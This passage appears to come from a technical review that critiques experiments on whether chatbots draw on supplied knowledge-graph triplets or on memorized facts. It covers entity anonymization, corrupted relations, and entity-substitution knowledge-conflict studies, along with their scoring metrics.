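| 7B | 76.04 | 76.37 | 79.11 | 80.45 |
| 14B | 84.84 | 89.19 | 87.04 | 89.89 |
| 32B | 85.56 | 89.75 | 87.69 | 90.73 |

The detailed prompt alone improved the two larger models about half as much as anonymization did. It improved the smallest model far more than anonymization did, by 3.07 points against 0.33. Anyone building a chatbot would do well to try a detailed prompt first, since it takes almost no effort and doesn't involve rewriting every conversation.

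Hiding the names still helped after the prompt was improved. The smallest model gained 1.34 points, up from 0.33, but the gain fell from 4.35 to 2.85 points for the 14B model and from 4.19 to 3.04 for the 32B model. The two remedies therefore seem to correct some of the same replies in the larger models. Some of those replies were probably detached to begin with. A prompt can't change how the formula scores a name, so if it raised the scores with names visible, the models had probably changed what they wrote.

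### Naturalness, coherence and a model judge

Sheikhi and colleagues used UniEval, a language model trained to rate text, to test whether anonymization makes replies worse. Naturalness fell by 1.4 to 3.5 points for five of the seven models and rose slightly for the other two. Coherence, meaning how well the reply fits the conversation, changed by less than a point for every model. The researchers call the effect on quality minimal and say some loss is expected when a method restricts what a model can write.

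Nearly all the coherence scores are between 98 and 99.5, which leaves little room for a difference to appear. The naturalness scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't say whether the real names were restored before UniEval rated the replies. The scores are more informative if they were. Otherwise, UniEval scored replies such as "P2 starred as well" about as high as ordinary English, although few users would find them as natural.

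This matters even more for another comparison, in which DeepSeek-R1-32B judged pairs of replies from the same model, one written with names visible and one with codes. It chose the better reply or rated them equally good, and the researchers randomized the order of each pair.

| Model that wrote the replies | Preferred the reply written with names | Equal | Preferred the reply written with codes |
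|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 36.27% | 22.29% | 41.44% |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 27.36% | 38.66% | 33.98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 29.01% | 34.18% | 36.81% |

Excluding ties, the judge preferred the anonymized version 53% to 56% of the time. If the replies still contained the codes, random order would not have hidden which version was which, and the judge could simply have preferred one format.

Sheikhi and colleagues conclude that anonymization improves the overall quality of the replies, but they only asked the judge which reply makes better use of the triplets, and warned it against replies with additional information or assumptions. That makes the comparison a second test of attachment, and in one way a better test than LLM-KAT, which doesn't penalize additions. The warning could explain why the judge preferred the smallest model's anonymized replies by five percentage points when LLM-KAT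 had found almost no difference, since a model that doesn't know that F1 is Iron Man can't add that it came out in 2008.

### Tom Hanks's wife

Sheikhi and colleagues present a conversation about Tom Hanks as a case in which anonymization prevented misinformation. Given the real names, the model assumed that Julia Roberts was Hanks's wife. When codes replaced the names, it corrected itself while reasoning about the wife and kept to the supplied facts.

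Hanks's wife is Rita Wilson. Roberts has only acted with him, in films such as *Charlie Wilson's War* and *Larry Crowne*. The model therefore can't have been recalling a fact, although the paper generally attributes detachment to the knowledge models acquire in training. The two actors' names often appear together in writing about films, and the model may have turned this association into a marriage. In that case, the training data contributed to the error without containing the claim. The model may also have produced a plausible woman's name because the conversation required a wife to make sense.

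One could investigate by asking the same model, with no other context, who Hanks is married to. If it answered "Rita Wilson", the model remembered the correct fact but didn't use it, so the usual explanation, that remembered facts push out supplied ones, would not apply to this reply. If it answered "Julia Roberts", it would have recalled something false.

The case also doesn't show that the codes prevented the mistake. The model's replies vary from run to run, so it might have avoided the mistake on a second attempt with the names visible. Finding out would require many runs of each version. Codes would remove the association between the two actors, since nothing in a model's training links P1 to P4, but a model could still invent a marriage between P1 and P4 if one seemed to fit the conversation.

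### Does a higher score mean greater reliance?

Sheikhi and colleagues infer from the higher scores that models rely more on the supplied facts when the names are hidden. But the gain reflects only the replies that changed. The models could have taken most of their right answers from memory when the names were visible, so a five-point gain doesn't mean that a model used its memory 5% of the time.

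Codes also remove wrong answers that the model could otherwise give. When the chatbot has to reply about Zodiac, the two triplets and the conversation before them mention only two people, P1 and P2, and the speakers have already discussed P1. A model that introduces someone new can therefore only choose P2. With names visible, it could also have mentioned Mark Ruffalo. The model may score higher even if it uses the triplet no more than before. A higher score is enough for a developer who only wants attached replies, but it is weak evidence that the model has become more inclined to follow its input. Even a model that ignored the relation "starred_actors" would naturally choose P2.

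An older experiment shows that a model can stop using its memory without getting better at using its input. In *A Causal View of Entity Bias in (Large) Language Models*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, sentences that conflicted with what it knew. In their example, Bill Gates goes to a Microsoft building. Asked whether the sentence describes him as a founder or a visitor, GPT-3.5 answered "founder".

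Wang and colleagues replaced the names with placeholders and told the model that each one could stand for any of three similar entities, such as Bill Gates, Steve Jobs or Jeff Bezos. Without that explanation, the memorization ratio fell to zero, meaning the model never gave the remembered relation, but its F1 score for identifying the right relation also dropped from 71.8 to 37.9.

The chatbots' task was easier because the triplets stated the relation and the codes showed whether something was a film or a person. This probably explains why hiding names raised their scores but lowered scores on most of the other tasks Deußer and colleagues tried.

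Remembered names can account for only part of the models' errors. DeepSeek-R1-32B fell 14.44 points short of a perfect score with names visible and 10.25 points short with codes, so about 70% of the shortfall remained when it could no longer supply the names from memory. For QwQ, about 60% remained. The models may have picked the wrong code from the input or made one up. In one of Deußer's examples, a model had to name a European country after the tool had hidden the word "Europe", and it answered with a generic country-name marker that was not in its input. Some of the remaining shortfall may also come from the extractor rather than the chatbots.

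### How much could the scoring explain?

Part of the gain could come from the scoring formula, because a placeholder such as P2 has no nickname or short form. With names visible, a reply that calls Jake Gyllenhaal "Gyllenhaal" scores only 0.67. If every loss were this large, about one in eight scored replies would have to shorten a name to explain DeepSeek-R1-32B's entire gain. That seems high for models that usually write names in full.

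Film titles are a more serious problem. QwQ's example table lists an original entity as "Zodiac (Crime Fiction Film)". Hardly anyone would say that whole label in conversation, so if the triplets also use it, a chatbot that correctly names Zodiac matches only one of four words and scores 0.4. When codes replace the names, the same answer is F2 and scores 1. Losing points this way on one scored reply in 14 would be enough to explain the 32B model's gain. Sheikhi and colleagues don't report how many entities have labels like this, but it should be easy to count them.

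The strongest evidence against this explanation comes from the smallest models. A quirk of the formula should help every model about equally, yet DeepSeek-R1-7B gained only 0.33 points. Either the formula contributes very little, or the small models lost almost as much by confusing the codes as they gained from easier scoring. The results with the detailed prompt also suggest a real change in behavior. Hiding the names probably did make the larger models more attached, but the effect could be well below the four to six points reported for most of them.

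The models might also have stated the supplied fact less often when placeholders replaced the names. LLM-KAT's average wouldn't show this because it leaves out replies that don't state the fact.

### The half-anonymized dataset

Because QwQ is expensive to run, Sheikhi and colleagues wanted to know whether a weaker anonymizer would be good enough. They made a dataset with half its examples from the original and half from the anonymized version. On this mixed dataset, the 14B and 32B DeepSeek models scored between their results on the original and fully anonymized datasets. The researchers conclude that anonymization still works with a weaker anonymizer but performs somewhat worse.

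The dataset doesn't test that. Every example in it is either fully anonymized or untouched, so its score should be close to the midpoint between the scores for full anonymization and none, whatever the reason for the gain. A weaker anonymizer would make mistakes within a conversation. It might replace "Robert Downey Jr." with P1 but leave "RDJ" unchanged, or hide a film in the triplet but not in the question about it. The dataset wasn't designed to include conversations like that, and their effect could be worse than leaving all the names in.

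| DeepSeek-R1 | With names | With codes | Midpoint | Half-anonymized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 76.04 | 76.37 | 76.2 | 75.31 |
| 14B | 84.84 | 89.19 | 87.0 | 86.15 |
| 32B | 85.56 | 89.75 | 87.7 | 87.24 |

All three scores are below the midpoint, and the smallest model scored lower on the mixture than on either full dataset. Silent replies can't fully explain this. If models were silent more often when they saw codes, the anonymized half would contribute fewer scored replies and raise the average by less. But to explain the 14B model's score, that half would have to make up only about 30% of the scored replies, which would require a very large difference in silence. The smallest model's 75.31 can't be a weighted average of 76.04 and 76.37, so something else must have varied between the runs and shifted the score by close to a point, perhaps the choice of examples or the replies themselves.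 This is another reason to disregard that model's gain of 0.33, and a good reason to repeat the runs.

### Newer models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have replicated the experiment or published LLM-KAT scores for models released in 2026. The closest follow-up is Okonkwo and Arpinar's study, which alters the entities and relations in the supplied facts instead of hiding the names.

Some evidence comes from simpler tasks. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well models turn triplets into text without a conversation to continue. Two other models judged the results. Among single-triplet texts from the four most recent models, which included Gemma-4-31B and GPT-5 mini, the judges flagged between 0.9% and 3.7% as unfaithful and at most 0.4% as leaving the fact out. The study labels these figures as faithfulness and coverage, but they make sense only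 as error rates. With five triplets, the share flagged as unfaithful rose to between 3.4% and 13.2%.

Recent models can therefore state a single fact almost perfectly when that is their only task. If they still fell 10 or 15 points short on OpenDialKG, the conversation or the scoring would be a more likely cause than being unable to put a triplet into words. But the two tasks use different data and measures, so only a new run on OpenDialKG would show whether the shortfall remains.

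Some newer systems let researchers identify the source of an answer without inferring it from the answer. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) sorts answers by whether they came directly from a search of the graph, from a mixture of partial search results and the model's own knowledge, or from the model's knowledge alone. It can do this because the search is a separate step that leaves a record. A chatbot that receives its triplets in the prompt provides no such record, so an experimenter still has to vary the input to find the source.

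### A control with invented names

A better experiment would replace the real names with invented ones that look ordinary. Zodiac could become "Marrow Creek", and Jake Gyllenhaal could become "Tobias Renwick". As with codes, the model would have no remembered facts about these names, but they would still sound normal in conversation and have surnames, short forms and several words, as real names do. The experimenter would first ask each model about the invented names to check that it doesn't associate them with anyone. Genres such as crime fiction would stay unchanged.

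Before scoring, the experimenter would map the invented names back to the real ones, as Deußer and colleagues already do with their codes, using a saved table of replacements. The mapping should go word by word, so that "Renwick" becomes "Gyllenhaal" and loses the same third of a point as the real name would. Using the real label, including any "(Crime Fiction Film)", when scoring both versions would be just as important. The extractor would then receive the same kinds of names in both, which would also remove any advantage from its memory of films.

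Each reply that leaves out the supplied fact would count as zero, and the share of silent replies would appear beside the score. QwQ should also rewrite a set of conversations without changing any names, to measure the effect of tidier wording. The main explanations predict different results:

| Main cause of the gain | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Models recognize the real names | Invented names score about as high as codes, and both beat real names |
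| Codes are easier to score | Invented names score about the same as real names |
| QwQ tidied the conversations | Rewritten conversations with real names also score higher |
| Models with codes are silent more often | The gain shrinks when silent replies count as zero |

More than one explanation could be true, and the sizes of the differences would show how much each contributes. Several runs per model would be enough to tell a real difference from the unexplained variation in the half-anonymized results.

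These comparisons use true triplets, so they would still not show whether a correct reply with real names came from the triplets or from the model's memory. Testing that requires making some of the triplets false. A false director works better than a false actor, because a film has many actors and one more doesn't contradict what the model remembers. The experimenter would ask the model who directed Zodiac, keep the example only if it answers "David Fincher", and then supply a triplet that names someone else. If the reply still names Fincher, the model took the name from memory.

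The same false triplet would also go into the version with invented names, where it contradicts nothing. Models will sometimes fail to state it there too, because they misread the triplet or talk about something else, and these failures give a baseline for ordinary mistakes. Suppose a model states the supplied director in 90% of replies with invented names and 70% with real ones. The drop with familiar names would be 20 percentage points, and counting the replies that name Fincher would show how much of it was due to recall.

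## Changing the relation and keeping the entities

LLM-KAT and KQA check whether a reply contains the right entity, but a triplet also specifies how its two entities are related. A chatbot that saw only the names Iron Man and Robert Downey Jr. could easily guess that Downey starred in the film, so it might get full marks without using the relation. Okonkwo and Arpinar tested whether models use the relation by changing it and keeping both names, and reported at SIGDIAL 2026 that models mostly use the entities and neglect the relations. That may well be true, but the way they measured changes in the replies makes it hard to tell.

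### Three versions of a triplet

For each test turn, the researchers gave a model three versions of the supplied knowledge:

| Version | Supplied knowledge |
|---|---|
| Intact | Iron Man, starred_actor, Robert Downey Jr. |
| Wrong relation | Iron Man, written_by, Robert Downey Jr. |
| Entities only | Entities: Iron Man, Robert Downey Jr. |

The rest of the prompt stayed the same. It included a description of the model as a knowledgeable conversational assistant, the topic, and an instruction to use the knowledge to continue the conversation naturally in one to three sentences. Unlike Sheikhi and colleagues' prompt, it had no instruction to stick to the knowledge, so a model that recognized the second version as false could reasonably have ignored it.

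The test turns came from two datasets. OpenDialKG supplied 3,216 turns with 175 relations. The researchers built the other, WoW-KG, by adding triplets from Wikidata, a large public knowledge graph, to conversations from Wizard of Wikipedia. It supplied 778 turns with 219 relations. Its relation labels, such as instance_of and country, are more abstract than OpenDialKG's, so their wording helps a model less.

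Okonkwo and Arpinar tested six models from 2024, a larger and a smaller one from each of three companies: OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, Meta's Llama-3.1 70B and 8B, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B and 7B.

### Measuring change with ROUGE-L

The researchers then compared the replies with each other. Their Relation Sensitivity Score (RSS) is

RSS = 1 − ROUGE-L(reply to the intact triplet, reply to the triplet with the wrong relation)

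ROUGE-L depends on the longest common subsequence of two texts, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that series has L words and the texts have m and n words, precision is L/m and recall is L/n. Combining them in the same way as answer F1 gives

ROUGE-L = 2L ÷ (m + n)

Identical replies have a ROUGE-L of 1 and therefore an RSS of 0. Replies with no words in common have an RSS of 1.

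RSS can't distinguish a new fact from a new phrasing. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) gives two sentences that make the same recommendation, "Targeted radiation therapy is suggested" and "We suggest targeted radiation therapy". Each has five words, and they share three in the same order, so ROUGE-L is 0.6 and RSS would be 0.4. "Robert Downey Jr. starred in Iron Man" and "Robert Downey Jr. wrote Iron Man" state different facts, but they have seven and six words and share five in the same order, so ROUGE-L is 0.77 and RSS is only 0.23. A model that followed the wrong relation exactly would therefore seem less sensitive to it than a model that only rephrased its reply.

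Free-form replies make this worse. A model allowed up to three sentences will usually add content unrelated to the triplet, and differences in that content count as much as a difference in the supplied fact.

### Blood Promise and The Apostle

Two examples from the talk illustrate a low score and a high one. In the first, the intact triplet was (Blood Promise, has_genre, young-adult fiction), and the wrong relation was starred_actors. The model gave identical replies to both, saying that Blood Promise is a young adult fantasy novel in Richelle Mead's Vampire Academy series, so RSS was 0. Okonkwo and Arpinar attribute this to entity salience, meaning that the model had already learned so much about the book that changing the relation made no difference.

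But the wrong triplet makes young-adult fiction an actor in a novel, and nobody could write a sensible reply that followed it. The two entities allow only one sensible relation, so a person who noticed the mistake would probably write the same reply to both versions of the triplet. The model evidently didn't need the correct label here. It may have ignored the wrong one or used it just enough to reject it.

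A model that knows the entities can also infer the relation between less obvious pairs. *On Exploring the Reasoning Capability of Large Language Models with Knowledge Graphs* (2023) describes a test in which models had to supply the missing relation for 100 pairs of entities from DBpedia, a knowledge graph based on Wikipedia. More advanced models did better. For a model that can infer the relation, the entities-only input effectively includes it.

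The second example was about *The Apostle*. When the triplet named Robert Duvall as the writer, the model replied that he wrote and directed this 1997 drama and starred in it as a Pentecostal preacher. When the relation was "sport played", it described him as a versatile actor with many roles, including baseball-related ones. The two replies share few words besides his name, and RSS was 0.771. Okonkwo and Arpinar call this surface-form confusion, because the model interpreted the label as ordinary English and wrote about the wrong subject.

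The label is the obvious source of the baseball, so the model doesn't seem to ignore relations. The triplet made Robert Duvall a sport, and mentioning his sports roles was a reasonable attempt to make sense of that. The prompt didn't define the relations, so the model could do little except read the label as English. Han and Lai (2026), in *From Symbolic to Natural-Language Relations*, argue that such labels are often too coarse and ambiguous. In biology, for instance, "part-of" can refer to taking part in a process or to a functional dependency. They recommend describing relations in natural language, which suits language models better.

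Okonkwo and Arpinar attribute the low scores to entity salience and the high ones to surface-form confusion, and count neither as genuine use of the relation. Together, these explanations cover every possible score, so RSS alone could never have shown that a model used relations properly. The evidence for entity salience is also weak, since its correlation with RSS was −0.108 on OpenDialKG and −0.071 on WoW-KG, accounting for about 1% of the variation or less.

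### The ratio

To put RSS in context, Okonkwo and Arpinar also measured how much the reply changed when they removed the relation entirely. They then divided one change by the other:

ratio = change from a wrong relation ÷ change from no relation

They interpret a ratio near 1 as a sign that the model ignores relations, because a wrong relation then disrupts the reply about as much as a missing one. Across the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the ratio ranged from 0.82 to 0.98:

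| Models | Dataset | Smaller model | Larger model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | OpenDialKG | 0.827 | 0.884 | +0.057 |
| GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o | WoW-KG | 0.824 | 0.874 | +0.050 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 70B | OpenDialKG | 0.821 | 0.959 | +0.138 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, 70B | WoW-KG | 0.856 | 0.917 | +0.061 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 32B | OpenDialKG | 0.915 | 0.978 | +0.063 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 32B | WoW-KG | 0.932 | 0.922 | −0.010 |

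A ratio doesn't reveal how large either change was. These three invented models all have a ratio of 0.90:

| Invented model | Change when the input is the same | Change from a wrong relation | Change from no relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.63 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

The slides from the talk give the ratios without the scores behind them or a baseline of repeated inputs, so the real models could resemble any of three hypothetical ones. Model A hardly changes its reply when the relation changes, while Model B rewrites most of it. Model C's wording varies so much from run to run that a wrong relation adds almost no further variation.

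Rauba and colleagues show why the baseline is necessary. They collect several replies to the original prompt and several to a changed one, and compare how similar the replies are within the first group and between the two groups. They then shuffle the replies between the groups many times to find out how often chance alone would produce a difference that large. In one test, they asked GPT-4 a medical question and told it to act as a doctor or as a comedian. On their scale, the doctor instruction changed the answers by 0.22 and the comedian instruction by 0.32, but only the comedian instruction's effect was distinguishable from chance. They measured similarity of meaning because they had found that word-overlap scores such as ROUGE reacted too strongly to small changes.

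The identical Blood Promise replies suggest that Okonkwo and Arpinar's models ran with little randomness. If a model always chooses its most likely next word, repeating the same prompt should give the same reply, and the baseline would be close to zero. But a trivial edit to the prompt can change an early word of the reply and then everything after it. A useful baseline would therefore include a harmless edit, such as changing "starred_actors" to "starred_actor".

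### Two incompatible expectations

Okonkwo and Arpinar expect a model that uses relations to have a high RSS, because its replies to the intact triplet and the wrong one should diverge. They also expect the ratio to be near 0, because a wrong relation should disrupt its replies much less than a missing one. No model can meet both expectations. The change from a missing relation can't exceed 1, so a ratio of 0.1 requires an RSS of 0.1 or less, which by the first standard is a sign that the model ignores relations.

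A model that follows every relation would write that Downey wrote Iron Man when given written_by. Given only the two names, it would probably rely on what it remembers and write that he starred in the film, as it would with the intact triplet. The wrong relation would then change its reply more than the missing one, so its ratio could be above 1 for well-known pairs. By this reasoning, ratios consistently below 1 are some evidence that the models don't follow every relation, although Okonkwo and Arpinar don't make this argument.

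The entities-only version also changes the format, replacing a triplet with a list of names. *KG-LLM-Bench* (2025) reports that how a graph is written out can shift a model's benchmark score by up to 17.5 percentage points. If the new format alone alters the reply, it adds to the change measured when the relation is missing and lowers the ratio. Writing the third version as a triplet with a neutral label, such as "related_to", would largely avoid this.

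The researchers also compared the two changes turn by turn with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. In all 12 cases, a wrong relation changed the replies less than a missing one (p < 0.001). They present this as proof that the finding is not noise. However, the test shows only that the two changes differ, while the researchers' argument depends on how similar they are. With hundreds or thousands of turns, even a slight effect of the format could produce such a p-value.

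### Are larger models worse?

Okonkwo and Arpinar conclude that larger models neglect relations more because they remember more about the entities. The larger model had the higher ratio in five of the six comparisons. The exception is Qwen on WoW-KG, where the ratio fell from 0.932 to 0.922, a difference small enough to be chance. The talk illustrated this pattern only with the Llama and Qwen results on OpenDialKG.

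The ratio can also rise when a larger model reacts to wrong relations exactly as a smaller one does. Suppose a wrong relation changes the replies of both models by 0.50. The large model is better at guessing a missing relation, so removing the relation changes its replies by only 0.52, compared with 0.60 for the small model. The ratio rises from 0.83 to 0.96, almost the same increase as for Llama on OpenDialKG. In this case the large model has more stored knowledge about the entities, but its replies depend no less on the supplied relation.

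### What the raters preferred

Three people also compared GPT-4o's replies generated with intact and corrupted triplets on 100 turns from OpenDialKG, without knowing which was which. They preferred the reply generated with the intact triplet 53% of the time and the one generated with the corrupted triplet 8% of the time. In 58% of judgments, they couldn't tell which reply came from the corrupted triplet.

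Okonkwo and Arpinar emphasize the 58%, which suggests that many wrong relations had little visible effect. But the raters' preferences favored the intact version by more than six to one, and they should have split about evenly if relations had no effect on GPT-4o's responses. This is the experiment's best evidence that relations made a difference, and it comes from a model with a ratio of 0.884.

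People may also be able to notice a worse reply without identifying the cause. Raters preferred one of the replies 61% of the time and couldn't identify the corrupted one 58% of the time. If both questions covered the same judgments, raters had a preference but couldn't tell which reply was corrupted in at least 19% of cases.

On turns with an RSS of 0, raters failed to find the corruption 95% of the time. This is expected, because an RSS of 0 means both replies contain the same words in the same order.

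### Scoring answers as right or wrong

Questions with a correct answer avoid some of these problems. Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, studied question-answering systems that combined BERT with a second network for processing a knowledge graph. They trained each system on the correct graph, then changed every relation in it and tested the system again without further training. These are the results for one system on two multiple-choice tests:

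| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| No graph | 53.41% | 62.00% |
| Correct graph | 56.87% | 66.80% |
| Relations swapped between triplets | 53.42% | 67.00% |
| Each relation replaced with an implausible one | 53.42% | 66.80% |

Replacing the graph's relations with wrong ones removed all of the graph's benefit on CommonsenseQA but none of it on OpenBookQA. The same kind of system can therefore depend on relations in one task and not in another, so there may be no single answer to whether models use relations.

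The choice of wrong relation also matters. Raman and colleagues trained an algorithm to find wrong relations that harmed performance as little as possible. With every relation changed in this way, the system still scored 55.21% on CommonsenseQA, keeping about half of the graph's benefit. These systems learned what each relation meant from training on the graph, whereas a large language model reads the label as text, so the results may not carry over to chatbots. The experimental design does carry over, because accuracy without a graph is a fixed baseline for the other scores.

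*Graph Evidence Is Not Enough* (2026) makes a similar comparison with newer systems, using readable, shuffled and missing graphs and questions on which random guessing scores 20%. The scoring method can still hide what a system has done. G-Retriever scored zero on biomedical questions when its answers had to follow a strict format, but 45.8% when the scorer extracted an answer from its output.

### Which relation does the reply state?

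Entity scores are poor at detecting when a chatbot ignores the supplied relation. Suppose a chatbot receives (Iron Man, written_by, Robert Downey Jr.) and replies that Downey starred in Iron Man. LLM-KAT either leaves the reply out of the average, because the reply names no writer, or wrongly counts Downey's name as correct and scores the reply 1. The chatbot loses no points in either case. Sheikhi's models could therefore have scored well on their true triplets by picking the right name and guessing the relation.

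A more direct test would use pairs of entities with several true relations and record which relation each reply states. Duvall wrote, directed and starred in *The Apostle*, so an experimenter could supply each of these facts in turn and ask for one sentence with one fact about the film. The one-fact limit is necessary because the model in the original experiment mentioned all three roles when the triplet contained only one. None of the facts contradicts the model's memory, so a conflict can't cause it to reject the supplied one. Suppose the model mentions Duvall's acting in 80% of replies when given only the entities. If it still does so in 80% when the triplet is about writing, the relation is not affecting its replies. If it switches to his writing, the relation has determined what it wrote.

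Placeholders would make the test stricter, because a model has no memory of what P1 did for the film F1. If it replies that P1 wrote F1 and, when the relation changes, that P1 directed F1, it must be using the relation. Comparing these results with those for real names would show whether recognizing the entities makes a model less likely to use the relation.

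## Supplying facts that contradict memory

When a triplet has the wrong relation, there is often no competing answer to look for in the model's reply. If experimenters replace the answer itself, they can look for two names, one from the model's memory and one from its input. For example, suppose a passage says the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model is asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. A model that answers "Taiwan" took the name from the passage, while one that answers "Germany" used its memory.

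A false fact shows much more clearly than a true one whether an answer came from the passage or from memory, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose a model gives the supplied answer 98% of the time when it uses the passage. When it relies on memory alone, it answers "Germany" 95% of the time and "Taiwan" 0.1% of the time. If the passage correctly says "Germany", that answer is only 1.03 times as likely from a model that used the passage as from one that didn't (0.98 ÷ 0.95), which is almost no evidence either way. If the passage falsely says "Taiwan", that answer is 980 times as likely from a model that used the passage (0.98 ÷ 0.001).

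### Germany becomes Taiwan

The Taiwan example comes from *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* by Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), who automated the test and called it entity substitution. They began with questions whose answer is a person, place, organization, date or number. They gave a model each question with a passage containing the answer, and kept the questions it got right. Software then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage, usually with an answer of the same type from another question, and the model answered the question again.

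The main models were versions of T5 that the group had trained to answer questions from a single retrieved passage. The version trained on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time. It went back to the original answer in up to 20% of cases, and a version trained on questions about news articles did so in up to 75%.

A question qualified if the model answered it correctly, but the model was given the true passage, so a correct answer didn't prove that it could have answered from memory. Some of the substituted facts may not have contradicted anything in its memory. Later researchers dealt with this by first asking each question without a passage.

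### What the memorization ratio leaves out

To summarize the results, Longpre and colleagues used the memorization ratio:

memorization ratio = p_o ÷ (p_o + p_s)

Here p_o is the share of replies with the original answer and p_s is the share with the substitute. In one set of their results, T5 gave the original answer 17% of the time and the substitute 47% of the time, so the ratio is 17 ÷ (17 + 47), or 27%. The other 36% of replies gave neither answer, and the ratio excludes them. A useless model that gave the original answer 2.7% of the time, the substitute 7.3% and something else 90% would also have a ratio of 27%.

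The group read 40 of the replies that matched neither answer. In 19 of them, the model had made something up. For example, one passage originally explained that "El Pollo Loco" means "The Crazy Chicken". After the software changed the meaning to "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". It neither followed the passage nor recalled the original answer, and the false fact in the input seems to have triggered this. Another eight replies gave one of the two expected answers in different words, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam", so exact-match scoring missed them.

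Some of the substituted passages were also hard to follow. When people marked the answer in a sample of them, they chose the substitute 82% of the time, whereas in unaltered passages they chose the true answer 91% of the time. Even a model that relied entirely on the passage would therefore have fallen well short of 100%.

The ratio was 27% for new questions whose answers had occurred in T5's training data, but only 1.5% for questions whose answers had not. For answers in the training data, the ratio also grew with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion. This growth was the most worrying result at the time, since the largest language models were already much bigger than the 11-billion-parameter T5.

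### A hundred passages instead of one

A year later, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) found in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* that similar models answered from memory far less often. They argued that testing with a single passage was unrealistic because most such systems retrieve many. They used Fusion-in-Decoder, a system built on T5 that can combine up to 100 passages, and replaced the answer in every passage that contained it. The table gives their results and those of Longpre's group. The share of replies with neither answer is the remainder.

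| Questions | Passages in training and testing | Original answer | Substitute | Neither | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Longpre) | 1 | 17% | 47% | 36% | 27% |
| Natural Questions (Chen) | 1 | 10.1% | 61.1% | 28.8% | 14.1% |
| Natural Questions (Chen) | 100 | 2.4% | 64.5% | 33.1% | 3.6% |
| TriviaQA (Chen) | 1 | 20.6% | 38.6% | 40.8% | 34.8% |
| TriviaQA (Chen) | 100 | 4.9% | 52.6% | 42.5% | 8.5% |

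With 100 passages, the ratio fell by about three quarters on both sets of questions, but the share of replies with neither answer rose slightly. The models gave the original answer much less often but still failed to give the supplied one in at least a third of cases.

The main cause seems to be the number of passages used in training rather than the number supplied with the question. On Natural Questions, a model trained with 100 passages but tested with one had a ratio of only 1.5%. A single retrieved passage contained the correct answer 48.5% of the time, so a model trained with one passage had to memorize many answers. A set of 100 contained the answer 88.7% of the time, so a model trained with 100 could learn to copy it.

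Longpre's own results support this explanation. Their models answered from memory more often when trained on less relevant passages. When the group added substituted passages to the training data, the ratio on training questions fell from 29.5% to 2.6%, and accuracy on unaltered questions with unfamiliar answers rose by seven percentage points. The two studies therefore disagree mostly because their models learned to use passages differently. Both provide little evidence about general chatbots, which answer without this kind of specialized training.

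### Fluent evidence for a false capital

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested general models, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. They suspected that substitution made the false evidence too easy to reject. In one example, replacing "Washington D.C." with "London" produced a sentence that described London as the capital of the USA and as having the Washington Monument. ChatGPT still answered "Washington D.C." The rest of the sentence supports that answer, so the passage mixes evidence for both cities.

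The group therefore had ChatGPT write passages from scratch. They first asked each model a question with no evidence and recorded its answer and explanation. They then chose a different answer and had ChatGPT invent support for it. A separate model checked that each text supported its intended answer. Finally, the researchers showed each model its own explanation and dropped the question if the model's answer changed, since its memory of that fact was evidently not firm. This left only questions that each model had answered consistently from memory, which Longpre's procedure hadn't guaranteed.

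The models chose between the remembered answer, the invented one and "uncertain". These are the memorization ratios on questions about well-known and obscure entities:

| Model | Two passages against memory | One passage on each side | Two passages supporting memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 43.0% | 99.8% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 65.4% | 99.8% |
| PaLM2 | 15.8% | 56.8% | 89.5% |

When all the supplied evidence contradicted their memory, the models nearly always abandoned the remembered answer. When one passage supported that answer and one contradicted it, GPT-4 chose the remembered answer about two thirds of the time, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias. The order of the passages also strongly affected some models. PaLM2 chose the remembered answer 38.6% of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 72.2% when it came second.

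Xie and colleagues attribute the result to the coherence of the new passages, but these also contained more evidence. For example, the passage naming Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France cites the government's website, mentions a royal palace and repeats the claim in different words. The multiple-choice format may have had the opposite effect, because it showed the model the remembered answer again. Still, the low ratios in the first column are hard to reconcile with the idea that large models persistently favor remembered answers.

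### Thirty-one models and six relations

*Memory vs. Context?* is the most thorough recent test. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller gave 31 open-weight models a false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital of Poland. The models range from GPT-2 (2019) to Qwen3 and Ministral-3, with up to 32 billion parameters. The questions also covered official languages, athletes' sports, who wrote particular books, and the founders and headquarters of companies.

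Larger models tended to give the remembered answer more often. Over all six relations, the rank correlation between a model's size and its share of remembered answers was 0.53, where 1 would mean that every larger model had a higher share than every smaller one. The share is out of all replies, including those that gave neither the remembered nor the supplied answer.

To check whether each model had the true fact in memory, the researchers removed the false statement and had the model complete a sentence such as "The capital of Poland is". GPT-2 and the Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters named none of the books' authors correctly, so they had no memory to override when they answered with a false author. But models with at least 1.4 billion parameters correctly gave at least 85% of the capitals and official languages, so false statements about those could conflict with memory.

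This baseline changes how the correlation with size looks:

| Relation | Remembered answers despite the false statement | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Official language | 58% | 0.43 |
| Capital | 30% | 0.48 |
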